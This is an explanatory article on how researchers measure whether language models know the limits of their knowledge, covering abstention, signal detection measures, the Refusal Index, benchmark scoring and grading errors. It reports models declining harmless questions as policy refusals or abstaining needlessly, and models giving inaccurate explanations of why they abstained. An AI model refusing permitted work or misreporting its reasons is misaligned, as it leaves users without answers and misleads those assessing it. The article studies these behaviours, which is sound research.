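# Prompting language models to reveal what they do not know

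## What a knowledge boundary is, and why a refusal does not locate it

A large language model writes text one fragment at a time, following statistical patterns learned from a vast body of writing. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, store many facts, and people use models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as reference works. These models also produce false statements as fluently as true ones, an error that researchers call hallucination. The line between the questions a model can answer correctly and those it cannot is its *knowledge boundary*. To reduce errors, users and developers try to get the model to reveal this boundary by telling it to admit ignorance, warning it that it makes mistakes, or questioning its answers. It is an open question whether such prompts help to find the boundary or only make the model decline more often.

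*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests models with questions such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" It was Oasis. A model might respond differently to this question in three separate conversations. In the first, the user asks only the question, and the model might reply "Oasis". In the second, the user adds "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'", a wording that *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested, and the model might reply that it does not know. In the third, the model answers "Oasis", the user asks "Are you sure?", and the model might apologise and name the Stone Roses. The model's parameters are the same in all three conversations. Someone who saw only the "I don't know" would wrongly conclude that the model did not know the answer.

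### Knowledge that depends on the wording

Siddiq, Sekerak and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models*, describe the boundary as a frontier that shifts with the task, the domain and the prompt. It is always relative to a way of asking. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, made the idea more exact by sorting knowledge into four types:

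- Prompt-agnostic known knowledge: the model answers correctly under every phrasing that testers try.
- Prompt-sensitive known knowledge: some phrasings bring the fact out and others fail.
- Model-specific unknown knowledge: people know the fact, but no phrasing gets it from this model.
- Model-agnostic unknown knowledge: nobody knows.

The survey draws three nested boundaries around these types. The outward boundary contains what the model gets right under every phrasing in the test. The parametric boundary adds whatever the model would get right under at least one possible phrasing, and the universal boundary includes everything people know and can express as a question. Testers can observe only the outward boundary directly. A correct answer is decent evidence that a model holds a fact, unless it was a lucky guess, but repeated failures are much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because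 an untried phrasing might still work.

Strong recent models hold many facts that they cannot readily produce. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to the point where the answer comes. They counted it as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without the passage, two of them in reverse (asking for the band given the club, say, when the source gives the band first). GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. Letting the models write out intermediate reasoning first cut the failures to 11–12%.

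Rewording alone had little effect in that study. Each question came in two phrasings, and 104 statistical tests found no significant difference between them, whereas reversing the direction of a question did hurt performance. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) trained a model to rewrite questions without changing their meaning, and the rewrites repeatedly turned correct answers into wrong ones, in larger models too. The two findings are compatible. Calderon and colleagues compared overall performance under two ordinary phrasings, and the average can stay the same while some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right. *Hallucination-R1* searched specifically for phrasings that produce wrong answers. A casual rewording probably won't change a model's total score much, but success or failure under one phrasing is weak evidence of whether the model knows a particular fact.

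A model may hold some facts that it never outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) put about 1,700 questions to three small open models and drew 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier to score candidate answers from the models' internal activity. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had not produced it in any of its 1,000 answers. They used only one phrasing per question, so the model might have produced some of these answers under a different phrasing.

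### Searching for the boundary

If one good phrasing can bring a fact out, an obvious move is to search for it. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models*, did so for models that are now several generations old, and set four requirements for any such search:

- Universality: it should work on most models, whatever their size and design.
- Truthfulness: the new prompt must keep the meaning of the original question, including its subject and the relation it asks about.
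- Robustness: the search should tend not to find prompts that produce answers the model does not hold.
- Optimality: it should uncover as much prompt-sensitive knowledge as possible.

Their method converts the question into the vectors that the model computes with, then adjusts them to make the correct answer more probable. A penalty keeps the altered question close to the original in the model's internal representation. When a vector comes close enough to that of an actual word, the method replaces it with that word's vector, so the search ends with a question written in words.

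On a standard set of facts, LLaMA2 answered 34% correctly when asked with one randomly chosen phrasing, 55% when a correct answer to any of the dataset's paraphrases counted, and 71% after the search. On a set of false facts, where a good method should find nothing, the search got LLaMA2 to produce the false answer 3.4% of the time. AutoPrompt, an earlier search method, did so 88% of the time, which makes it closer to an attack than a test of knowledge.

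The 71% is still somewhat too high, because human checkers judged that only 80% to 86% of the rewritten prompts, depending on the model, kept their meaning. One of the showcase examples changes "Isatis tinctoria is a source of" to "Isatis tinctoria, a source of the natural dye", which gives away that the answer, indigo, is a dye. The search also needs the correct answer as its target, so it can audit a model on facts the tester already knows, but it can't help someone decide whether to trust a reply.

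*REIN* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, samples several replies to a question and places the question inside the model's knowledge boundary if at least one reply is correct. The result depends on the model's current state, the number of samples and the sampling procedure, so *REIN* does not treat the absence of a correct reply as proof that the model lacks the knowledge.

In *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026), Wang and Lu tried to find the questions automatically. They had one model write questions for three smaller ones and steered it with reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for useful actions. The reward was the change in the entropy of the smaller model's reply from one question to the next. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible words. The replies fell into two clusters, and Wang and Lu placed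 questions whose replies had entropy of 40 or less inside the boundary and those at 170 or more beyond it.

The method seems to separate quiz questions from essay questions at least as much as it separates what the model knows from what it doesn't. In the paper's examples, "Are there limits to human creativity?" scored 211 and "What challenges might future telemedicine face?" scored 206. Both invite a long reply with many acceptable wordings, which would raise the entropy whatever the model knows. "What treaty ended the Russo-Persian War?" scored 27, well inside the boundary, although Russia and Persia fought several wars and ended them with different treaties.

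### Four reasons for declining

The telemedicine example raises a wider problem, because a model can have several reasons for not giving a straight answer. It may lack the fact, or the question may have no answer. *Know2Guess* (Meng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes an unanswerable question built around invented names: "Which artist created the mural 'Northern Survey' for the Alderport civic hall in 2006?" A question may also leave out necessary context. Another question in the paper mentions a catalogue that credits two editors without identifying the lead editor, then asks who the lead editor was. Finally, policy may forbid a reply, as when someone asks for a private person's home address.

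The literature does not always distinguish abstention from refusal. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query because of the query itself, the model's knowledge or human values. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) sorts refusals into 16 categories under the headings "cannot" and "should not". It is clearer to use *abstention* when a model declines because it lacks the knowledge or confidence to answer, and *refusal* when it declines for reasons of policy or safety.

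The remedies also differ. A missing fact calls for a search engine, missing context calls for a clarifying question, and an invented mural calls for a correction. One way to test for a missing fact is to supply it. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) did this with retrieved passages, and accuracy rose across all the models and datasets. The model still got some physics and chemistry questions wrong with the passage supplied, so a missing fact was not the only problem in those cases.

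A bare rate of "I don't know" combines all these reasons for not answering, which can badly mislead. Meng and colleagues made each model label its reply as an answer, a "don't know" or a policy refusal. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, chose policy refusal for 67% of a test of harmless questions on subjects such as trivia and science. Counting all non-answers together would have made the model look appropriately cautious. Benchmarks of unanswerable questions can also mix the reasons. For example, the automated judge in *AbstentionBench* (2025) accepts both "I don't know" and a reply that points out a flaw in the question.

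Asking a model why it abstained is not a reliable way to find the boundary either. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave three models logic problems whose correct answer was always "true" or "false", but also let them answer "Unknown". The models did so about a third of the time. When the researchers asked whether the cause was the model's own inability or an unanswerable problem, the models chose the unanswerable problem in 95–100% of cases, even though every problem had an answer.

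*PhantomBench* (2026) found that a model's behaviour on concepts that do not exist reliably predicts its behaviour on rare real ones. Invented questions can therefore stand in for hard ones when the aim is to predict how often a model makes up an answer, but they cannot show which real facts it lacks.

### Right or wrong, doubted or not

To judge whether a prompt helps, we need to know whether the model's answer to each question is right and whether the response expresses doubt. A response can express doubt by abstaining or by including a *hedge*, which is wording or a number that signals uncertainty while still giving an answer. The combinations form a table with four cells.

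| | Not doubted | Doubted |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Useful answer | Needless doubt (a *false abstention* if the model declined) |
| Wrong answer | Confident error | Justified doubt |

When a model abstains, the tester cannot see the answer it would have given, and that answer decides which row of the table the question belongs in. To get this *forced answer*, the tester has to ask again and rule out abstention. Otherwise half of the table stays empty. Meng and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B abstained on every question that had no answer, but also on 312 of the 867 that had one. They call those 312 abstentions unnecessary. Some surely were, but declining was right where the model would have answered incorrectly. They ran their answer-only prompt on other models but not on this one, so nobody can tell which of the 312 were unnecessary.

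Ling and colleagues removed the "Unknown" option and reran the problems on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they could solve some of these problems, though fewer than the raw figure suggests, because a model that solved a third and guessed on the rest would score about the same. Without the "Unknown" option, the models averaged 79% on the full set. The problems they had abstained on were therefore harder than average, and the abstentions carried some information about where the models would fail.

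A single right or wrong reply is only a rough sign of whether a model knows the answer. *Purging the Gray Zone* (An, Lou and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can guess correctly by luck or be marked wrong because of formatting. The paper also found that "known" and "unknown" questions overlap broadly in the models' internal states.

A prompt can change the model's *willingness* to answer, the *answers* themselves, or *discrimination*, which is how well the model's doubt separates its wrong answers from its right ones. Here are made-up counts for 100 questions, before a prompt and after each kind of change on its own.

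| | Right, not doubted | Right, doubted | Wrong, not doubted | Wrong, doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 54 | 6 | 28 | 12 |
| Less willing to answer | 41 | 19 | 16 | 24 |
| Better answers | 63 | 7 | 21 | 9 |
| Better discrimination | 54 | 6 | 16 | 24 |

The less willing model makes fewer confident errors than before, but it is no better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones by d′, a standard measure of discrimination (the Refusal Index is another). Its confident errors fall from 28 to 16, and the share of its undoubted answers that are right rises from 66% to 72%, but it also needlessly doubts 13 more answers. The model with better discrimination catches the same errors without these extra doubts. Anyone who reports only the abstention rate, or only the accuracy of the remaining answers, can mistake a more cautious model for one with better discrimination.

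Plain instructions to abstain often produce the cautious pattern. *Dr. No* (2026) used one as a baseline, mainly for models that answer questions about images, and describes it as a coarse global control that increases abstention on both unanswerable and answerable questions.

When Meng and colleagues replaced their standard prompt with a more compact one, Llama-3-8B went from abstaining on 11% of the unanswerable questions to abstaining on 73%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell only from 41% to 37%. Some of this change may reflect better discrimination, but the model may also have been reacting to the style of the questions. Given one question of each kind, a simple statistical filter that saw only letter and word patterns could pick out the unanswerable one about 98% of the time. Recognizing that a question is about something invented is also a different skill from recognizing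 one's own mistakes. Under the standard prompt, Llama-3-8B answered nearly every ordinary question and got more than half of them wrong. Abstaining more often on unanswerable questions does not show that it had become better at recognizing those errors.

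## Measuring whether a model knows which answers are wrong

Signal detection theory can show whether a prompt has changed how well a model tells its right answers from its wrong ones, or only how willing it is to answer. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint sights and sounds, and it has since been applied to medical diagnosis and eyewitness identification. Cacioli (2026) adapted it to factual questions in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, treating each question as a trial in which the model has more or less evidence that its answer is right.

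### Two overlapping curves

The theory places each question on a scale from complete confidence to complete doubt. It assumes that the questions a model would get wrong form a bell curve on this scale, and that the questions it would get right form a second bell curve, centred closer to complete confidence. The curves overlap because a model is sure of some wrong answers and unsure of some right ones.

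The model abstains when its doubt exceeds a certain level, its *criterion*. A prompt that lowers the criterion makes the model abstain on more of its wrong answers and more of its right ones. How many right answers it loses for each error it avoids depends on d′, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations.

Nobody can observe the curves directly, but two percentages are enough to calculate the gap. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, give the general formula, which for abstention becomes:

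d′ = z(share of wrong answers doubted) − z(share of right answers doubted)

The function z converts a share into a distance from the centre of a bell curve. It is 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and about −1 for 16%. For example, if a model abstains on half of the questions it would get wrong, its criterion lies at the centre of the wrong-answer curve. Adding the same two z values and multiplying by −½ gives c, the criterion's distance above the midpoint between the two centres. A lower c means the model abstains more readily.

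Suppose a model gets 500 questions right and 500 wrong when forced to answer all 1,000. With a plain prompt that lets it abstain, it abstains on 20% of the questions it would get wrong and 5% of those it would get right. With a cautious prompt, those rates rise to 60% and 29%.

- Plain prompt: z(20%) is −0.84 and z(5%) is −1.64, so d′ is 0.80 and c is 1.24.
- Cautious prompt: z(60%) is 0.25 and z(29%) is −0.55, so d′ is 0.81 and c is 0.15.

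The criterion has moved a long way down the scale, but the curves are still the same distance apart, so the model is no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The cautious prompt removes 200 wrong answers and 120 right ones, which raises accuracy on the questions the model attempts from 54% to 64%. Someone for whom an error would be very harmful might gladly accept that trade.

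The same arithmetic works for any experiment that reports both shares, including a published test of warnings about errors. The calculation fails when either share is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. The usual remedy, a log-linear correction, adds 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total number of questions.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used d′ to measure how well models' refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones, rather than wrong answers from right ones. They tested 13 models with system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's message, some stressing direct answers and others stressing refusal of harmful requests. All 13 models had a lower criterion under the refusal prompts, averaging 0.30 against 0.55 under the direct-answer prompts. After allowing for other factors, prompt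 type accounted for 29% of the variation in the criterion but only 8% of the variation in d′. More precise instructions made the models more ready to refuse but did not reliably improve d′.

Recognizing a dangerous request is a different task from recognizing one's own mistake, so these numbers do not apply to abstention. Gupta and Tanwisuth also tested the three strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on only 28 to 30 requests each. Their experiment still shows that a large change in behaviour can come almost entirely from a change in the criterion.

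### Why common scores mislead

A simple check on any score is to work out what a model would get by abstaining on every question. *Abstention rate* fails this check. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) includes a 100-question test on which a program that always printed "ABSTAIN" would score 100%, because the model has no supporting evidence for any of the questions and abstaining is always correct. In a separate test, the instruction to abstain made GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini decline 10% of the answerable questions. The 100-question test cannot detect this problem because it contains no answerable questions.

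*Accuracy on attempted questions* is undefined for a model that attempts nothing, but it can reach 100% for a model that answers a single easy question. If a model is even slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, this accuracy rises whenever the model abstains more readily, as in the example.

The *F-score* is an attempt to balance the two. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, introduced it with SimpleQA, OpenAI's test of 4,326 short factual questions. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The F-score is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among attempted questions. With c correct, i incorrect and n not attempted, it simplifies to:

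F = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

Wei and colleagues acknowledged a loophole: a model always improves its expected score by guessing when it is at least 50% sure. Guessing can also help at lower confidence. Replacing an abstention with a guess adds 1 to the F-score's denominator and, if the guess is right, 2 to its numerator, so the guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is greater than half the current F-score. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 35% and left 35% of the questions unattempted, so it would have gained by guessing wherever it had better than a 17.5% chance. GPT-4o attempted 99% of the questions and got 61% of the whole test wrong, yet it scored higher, at 38%.

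Wei and colleagues also described a score without this loophole. A correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses a fixed number of points. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a model must answer more than 90% of its attempted questions correctly to score above zero, and none of the models they tested did.

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 6,000 specialist questions, sets the penalty for a wrong answer at one point. The net score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, as a percentage of all questions. A model that always abstained would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models tested in the paper. The best current models score far above 0. Gemini 4 Carbon leads *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), a revised version of the benchmark, with 54. But the score still combines knowledge,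 discrimination and the criterion. In the invented example, changing only the criterion raises it from 7.5 to 15.5.

The benchmark's *hallucination rate* is even easier to misread. It divides the number of wrong answers by the number of all replies that were not fully correct, including abstentions. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy in the 2025 test at 39%, yet its hallucination rate was 81%. Earlier in 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. A model of that size can answer few specialist questions correctly, so it must have declined most of the test or given partial answers. Even a needless abstention lowers the rate, because it enlarges the denominator. If the model in the example abstained on 100 more questions that it would have answered correctly, its hallucination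 rate under the plain prompt would fall from 76% to 64%.

| | Plain prompt | Cautious prompt | Always abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention rate | 12.5% | 44.5% | 100% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 54% | 64% | undefined |
| F-score | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Net score | 7.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | 76% | 31% | 0% |
| d′ | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0 (after correction) |

Judged by the F-score, the cautious prompt made this model worse. Judged by the net score, it made the model twice as good.

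When a model gives a confidence with each answer, *calibration error* measures how far those confidences are from its accuracy. The usual method is to sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compares two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence every time and is right 90% of the time, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence is useless for finding the errors. Model B is right 80% of the time and reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. Its calibration error is 0.16, but discarding the answers given at 60% would remove every mistake.

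*AUROC* is a better measure of discrimination for graded confidence. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Model A scores 0.5, which is no better than chance, and Model B scores the maximum of 1. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 0.8 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71. Calibration still matters to anyone who reads confidence as a probability, or who tells a model to answer only when its confidence is above a stated threshold.

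### The Refusal Index

Most replies contain no confidence number, so it is useful to measure discrimination from abstentions alone. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, designed the Refusal Index for this purpose. By "refusal" they mean abstention. Each question has some probability that the model will abstain on it, and some probability that the model's answer would be wrong. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two:

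Refusal Index = ρ_S = correlation(rank of abstention probability, rank of error probability)

The index is a rank correlation, so it depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no relationship. A prompt that raises all the abstention probabilities without changing their order does not affect the index.

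A single reply reveals neither probability, so Pan and colleagues estimate the correlation from two passes through the questions:

1. In the first pass, the model may answer or abstain. A grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or abstained.
2. In the second pass, the model gets only the questions on which it abstained, with an instruction that it must always answer. The grader marks these forced answers as right or wrong.
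3. Every question now belongs to one of four groups: answered and right, answered and wrong, abstained and right when forced, or abstained and wrong when forced.

Pan and colleagues then find the correlation that best explains the sizes of the four groups. They use a Gaussian copula, a formula for how two quantities vary together, however each is distributed on its own. Each question gets two hidden scores, one for the model's tendency to abstain and one for its tendency to be wrong. Both scores follow standard bell curves, with correlation ρ between them. The model abstains if the first score exceeds a threshold τ_R, and its answer is wrong if the second exceeds a threshold τ_W.

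The overall rates determine the thresholds. If the model abstains on a share r of the questions and would get a share μ wrong when forced, then τ_R = z(1 − r) and τ_W = z(1 − μ). Only ρ remains unknown. Each possible value of ρ predicts a certain share of questions in each of the four groups, and the method picks the value that makes the observed counts most probable. A standard formula then converts it to a rank correlation:

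ρ_S = (6/π) arcsin(ρ/2)

In the invented example, the model under the plain prompt abstains on 12.5% of the questions and would get 50% wrong, with 10% falling in both groups. These figures give a ρ of about 0.46 and a Refusal Index of 0.45. Under the cautious prompt, the index is 0.46. The published code returns 0 for a model that always abstains.

The index also predicts how many correct answers a model will keep as it abstains more often. The model keeps all its correct answers when it never abstains and none when it always abstains. Between these extremes, the number of correct answers follows a curve, which is higher for a model with a higher index. A prompt that changes only the criterion should move the model along its own curve.

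### Four prompts of rising caution

Pan and colleagues tested this prediction on SimpleQA with four system prompts. Each prompt included ten worked examples, of which none, one, four or six showed the reply "UNANSWERED". The instructions also changed, and the strongest version told the model to prefer admitting ignorance to risking a wrong answer. The test therefore shows the joint effect of the instructions and the examples.

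The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean, measures how much each score changed between prompts. Averaged over five models, it was 0.09 for the Refusal Index, 0.19 for accuracy on attempted questions, 0.22 for the F-score and 0.39 for the abstention rate. It was 0.47 for a weighted score meant to penalize wrong answers, but this figure is hard to interpret because Pan and colleagues define the score with a penalty of 0.2, while the values in their full results equal the negative of the share of wrong answers.

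Between the least and the most cautious runs, the index rose slightly for two of the models and fell slightly for two others, so caution brought no consistent improvement. The exception was Gemma-3-12B, whose index had a coefficient of variation of 0.23 and was higher in the most cautious run than in the least cautious by 42% of its average. Gemma may have discriminated better when it was cautious, but the evidence is weak because it got only about 5% of the questions right, which leaves few right answers to compare with the wrong ones. The paper also gives Gemma's index as 0.25 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.19, which does not contain the estimate, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong.

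The index is stable, and it also distinguishes between models, as a good measure must. Across 16 models, it ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. It also correlated at 0.85 with an AUROC that Pan and colleagues calculated by asking each question 100 times and counting the abstentions.

The Refusal Index can reverse the ranking that the F-score gives. Claude 3.5 Haiku abstained on 93% of SimpleQA and had an F-score of 0.05, while GPT-4.1 abstained on 6% and scored 0.35. But Haiku scored 0.52 on the Refusal Index against GPT-4.1's 0.28, because its abstentions better matched the questions it would have got wrong. Most people would still find GPT-4.1 more useful as a reference work.

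Pan and colleagues' claim that the Refusal Index ranks models consistently is only partly true. They compared rankings across eight tests using Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. W was 0.90 for the F-score and 0.47 for the Refusal Index. When they removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, W fell to 0.39 for the F-score but barely changed for the index, at 0.49. The F-score's consistency comes mainly from some models knowing more than others.

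The method assumes, among other things, that the Gaussian copula correctly describes the hidden scores. Pan and colleagues compared it with three alternatives and found that it fitted best on average. This is a weak test because, once the overall rates are fixed, a table of four groups has only one free number, which most such formulas can match. The experiment with four prompts is a better test because a single value of ρ has to fit several abstention rates.

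Another assumption is that a forced answer matches the one the model would have given had it not abstained. When models answered the same question under two different prompts, both answers received the same mark more than 90% of the time, which gives the assumption some support. But the grader marks a reply wrong if the model still declines in the second pass. A model that often did so would get too high an index, because its abstentions would look justified. Pan and colleagues report that most models rarely decline when told to answer. They also caution that the index needs about 25% more questions than the F-score for the same precision, and that it may not suit policy refusals or tasks other than factual questions.

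### Graded confidence

An abstention is a yes-or-no signal, but a graded signal can be used to check one of the assumptions behind d′, that the two bell curves are equally wide. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli put 8,000 questions to four small open models at seven settings, for a total of 224,000 answers. He measured confidence as the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer.

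If the curves were equally wide, a plot of one z value against the other would be a line with a slope of 1. The slopes ranged from 0.78 for Mistral-7B to 1.18 for the base version of Llama-3-8B. With Mistral's slope, lowering the criterion enough to raise false abstentions from 5% to 29%, as in the invented example, would make d′ appear to rise by about 0.3 even though the curves had not moved. Small changes in d′ between two prompts are therefore weak evidence of better discrimination.

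A more basic difficulty is that discrimination depends on how hard the task is. Servajean and Servajean gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium three tasks, each with two possible answers: whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether the word "the" had been deleted from it. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For each task, the study calculated a task d′, which measures how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of sentence, rather than how well it spots its own errors. AUROC closely followed task d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. A model can therefore seem to know its limits better on one task than on another just because the first task is easier for it.

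Psychologists correct for this with *meta-d′*, the task d′ an observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings if it used all the available evidence to make them. Dividing meta-d′ by the actual task d′ gives the M-ratio, which is 1 when the confidence ratings use all the evidence behind the answers. The three models had M-ratios between about 0.65 and 0.90. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not, so task difficulty probably explains the differences in AUROC.

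Meta-d′ does not fit open-ended questions such as "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", because it needs a first decision between two alternatives. A researcher could treat "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence. Cacioli points out that this forces the M-ratio close to 1, whatever the model does. An earlier version of the study had used the M-ratio in this way, and the remaining differences between models almost perfectly tracked the unequal widths of their curves. Servajean and Servajean accept that such relabelling is possible but warn that it may violate the method's assumptions. In the survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe converting multiple-choice questions into questions with two options to get around the problem. This changes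 the task, because choosing between two names is easier than recalling one.

Cacioli replaced the M-ratio with *metacognitive information*, which requires no first decision and no bell curves:

metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of correctness, which measures how uncertain we are that an answer is right before we see the model's confidence. It is highest, at one bit, when half the answers are right. I(correct; confidence) is the mutual information, which measures how much seeing the confidence reduces that uncertainty. The ratio is 0 if confidence gives no information about whether an answer is right, and 1 if we can always tell from it. Because small samples inflate the estimate, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values 2,000 times, measured how much information appeared by chance, and subtracted it.

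The four models scored between 0.15 and 0.30, so even the best signal removed less than a third of the uncertainty. When Cacioli kept only the most confident half of the answers, accuracy rose by 26 points for the base version of Llama-3-8B, which had the highest metacognitive information, and by 17 points for Gemma-2-9B, which had the lowest. But AUROC ranked the four models in the same order, so the new measure did not change which model's confidence was judged most useful.

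Metacognitive information is a poor measure when the only signal is whether the model abstained. In the invented example, it rises from 4% under the plain prompt to 7% under the cautious one, although d′ barely changes. A yes-or-no signal carries more information when both responses are common, so the measure partly reflects the model's criterion for abstaining.

Discrimination can also improve because the answers get worse. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli varied temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words. As temperature rose, AUROC increased for all three models, while base Llama-3-8B's accuracy on one dataset fell from 59% to 34%. Cacioli attributes the higher AUROC to a wider spread of probabilities rather than a gain in knowledge. In the later study, which used corrected grades and a narrower range of temperatures, metacognitive information changed little for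 three of the four models. Changing the prompt could also change the forced answers, so testers need to check for this before crediting a prompt with better discrimination.

### Errors in automatic grading

Every measure described so far depends on knowing which answers are right, and a program usually decides that. SimpleQA uses a language model to compare each reply with a reference answer. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. They estimate that about 3% of the benchmark's questions are faulty, for instance because reputable sources contradict each other.

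The grading rules also affect what counts as doubt. SimpleQA's grader marks a right answer as correct even if the model says it is not sure, and marks a wrong answer as incorrect however much the model hedges. But an approximate number can count as "not attempted". When the question is how many citations a paper has and the reference answer is 120,000, the grader treats "around 100k" as an abstention. A prompt that makes a model hedge more may therefore not change its score, while one that makes it round its numbers may appear to make it abstain.

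Cacioli's work shows how badly a grader can distort results. Earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* reported that the less accurate a model was, the more informative its confidence. Across the four models, the rank correlation between accuracy and metacognitive information was −1.00. The scoring program accepted an answer only if its text was identical or very similar to a name on an approved list. It would accept "Oasis" but reject "The band that played its first gig there was Oasis", because most of the characters in the longer answer do not match.

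The error affected the models unequally because some write longer answers than others. A check against 1,200 human judgements found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed it to accept any answer that contained an approved name, which raised agreement with the human judges from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 points, and its metacognitive information fell from 0.33, the highest of the four, to 0.21, the third highest. The correlation with accuracy weakened to −0.80 on one set of questions and disappeared on the other. With only four models, even −0.80 is little evidence of a pattern, and Cacioli withdrew the claim.

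In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli had already found that the scoring program missed 30% of correct answers, but argued that this would not change the order of the results, because the same questions would produce the same wordy answers at every temperature. That argument does not apply to comparisons between models that differ in wordiness. Even the corrected program is wrong about 18% of the answers it rejects, and this share differs between models by a factor of 2.4.

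The same problem can affect comparisons between prompts. A prompt that makes a model add caveats also makes its answers longer, so a scoring program that penalizes length would mark more of them wrong. Accuracy would seem to fall and discrimination would seem to change, even if the model gave the same names and dates as before.

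## Asking a model whether it knows the answer

The most direct way to look for the limits of a model's knowledge is to ask the model. A user can ask whether it knows the answer before it responds, ask it to state its confidence or hedge as it answers, or show it a finished answer and ask whether that answer is correct. The timing determines what evidence the model has.

| When | Typical question | What the model can use | What the tester reads | Main risk |
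|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | "Can you answer this?" | The question alone | Yes or no, or the probability of "yes" | The model judges how hard the question looks |
| With the answer | "How confident are you, from 0 to 100?" | The question and the answer it is writing | A number or a hedging word | Habits of wording decide the number or the hedge |
| After the answer | "Is this answer correct?" | The question and a finished answer | True or false, or the probability of "true" | The model finds its own mistakes plausible |

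### Before the answer

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, called the first kind of judgement P(IK), the probability that "I know". They trained a model with 52 billion parameters to estimate this probability rather than asking it. They drew 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, and the model learned to predict from the question alone how often its answers would be right. They also considered having the model state a percentage in words, but dropped the idea when early experiments showed no major gains.

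The trained predictor had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions, but only 0.62 on school maths problems and 0.61 on a test of completing passages from stories. Much of what the model had learned about its limits on trivia therefore did not carry over to other tasks. Training on more kinds of task, though still not on the maths problems, raised the maths figure to 0.75.

A model might also score well because it has learned which questions are hard for any model. To check, Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability trained on different text. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own successes than the other's, so the predictions contained at least a little information about the particular model.

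Plain questions to an ordinary chat model gave weaker results. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, asked five models whether they could answer each question in three tests. Separately, they had the models answer every question. The second step supplies the forced answers, so d′ can be worked out from the published percentages. Here are the results for GPT-4 and the ChatGPT of 2023:

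| Model and test | All questions declined | Right answers declined | Wrong answers declined | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, TriviaQA | 9% | 6% | 17% | 0.55 |
| GPT-4, Natural Questions | 15% | 4% | 21% | 0.94 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 55% | 32% | 64% | 0.82 |
| ChatGPT, TriviaQA | 25% | 18% | 41% | 0.71 |
| ChatGPT, Natural Questions | 57% | 46% | 63% | 0.45 |
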